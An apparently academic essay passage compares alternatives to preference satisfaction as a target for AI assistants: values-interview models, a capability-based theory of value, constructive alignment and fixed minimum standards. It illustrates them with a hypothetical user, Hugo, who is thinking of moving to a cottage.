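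A thick model restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. In one version, values are criteria that people attend to when choosing and don't treat merely as means to something else, so being a good friend would count but getting rich usually would not. The model can also record that one value improves on another, for example by correcting an omission.

Edelman and colleagues describe a trial of this approach, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with positions such as following the Bible. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned chances for the girl to talk to trusted mentors or connect the decision with her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one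 value instead of another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

Hugo's assistant would ask what he focuses on when he pictures life in the cottage. He might say long mornings without interruption and a walk before work. The assistant could then look for a place near his friends that offers both, perhaps a quiet flat beside a park. This seems better than either obeying him or refusing, because it gives him a new option and a reason to consider it.

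But he may simply want a cottage. The approach has to class that wish as a value or a mere taste, and Edelman and colleagues assume that most people would recognise the difference. Their 89 per cent figure is also about fairness, so it doesn't show that people are better off when an assistant acts on the values they name in an interview. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

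### Keeping the way back open

Two proposals from 2026 put less weight on what Hugo values now and more on how he may come to change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines economic value as a contribution to people's lasting capability to flourish. That value includes informed choice, freedom from manipulation, the ability to leave and the capacity to revise one's ends. An AI system could faithfully pursue a person's stated objective while gradually making it harder for them to drop it. Ruan counts this as a loss in itself, whereas on a preference-satisfaction account it counts against the system only if the person minds.

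The assistant should then arrange the move so that Hugo can undo it. It might negotiate a break clause in the lease and sublet the flat for six months instead of giving it up. This approach doesn't require knowing whether he will like the cottage, which helps when neither of them can tell.

But keeping options open has drawbacks. Hugo pays for the break clause, and he may settle in less well if he knows he can leave. Some people want to give up the option of turning back because they don't trust themselves to persist. Ruan treats the capacity to revise one's ends as one of several parts of value and deliberately gives no formula for weighing it against the others, so the theory doesn't settle how much Hugo should pay for the break clause.

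Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask designers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. Hugo's wish to escape the traffic may be a short-term want, while seeing his friends is part of how he sees himself. The assistant would check that its influence leaves him with preferences he endorses on reflection and protects him from manipulation. But this standard relies on idealised preferences, so it raises the same questions about how long he should reflect and what he should know when he does.

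### The preferentist's answer

Other replacements for preference satisfaction also depend on idealised preferences. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that rejects aggregated preferences as a target, proposes that every AI system should be competent and keep to factual accuracy, honesty and the law. It justifies this fixed minimum as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. A preferentist can reasonably reply that this justification appeals to informed preferences.

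The same goes for negotiated standards, because people judge a proposed rule partly by whether they prefer it to the alternatives. If Hugo doesn't know what he wants, he may not know what to ask for in a negotiation either. A standard based on what people *would* agree to must also specify the conditions of the imagined agreement, such as how much the parties know and how much bargaining power they have. These are close to the conditions that made idealised preferences controversial.

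A preferentist can also ask who sets the standards. Hugo has some authority over his own life, but a company that writes rules for a good assistant has none over it, and the company may profit from an assistant that signs many leases. Gabriel says that deciding who may choose the principles is one of the two main difficulties for his own proposal, and Ruan requires any theory of value to specify who sets its standards and how others can challenge them. Both ask for fair procedures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and suggest that standards should rest on reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. This test doesn't reduce to counting preferences, but someone must still judge which rejections are reasonable.

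This defence shows that preferences are hard to do without, but not that agents should maximise their satisfaction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep preferences as evidence about people's values, and the good assistant they describe still has to learn what each user prefers. Agreeing on a few rules for assistants also requires much less of people than ranking every possible outcome. Hugo has no idea what January in the cottage is like, but he has dealt with pushy salesmen and with friends who kept quiet when they should have spoken. He can probably say whether he wants an assistant that warns him once and then does as he asks, although his answer might change after he has spent January there.
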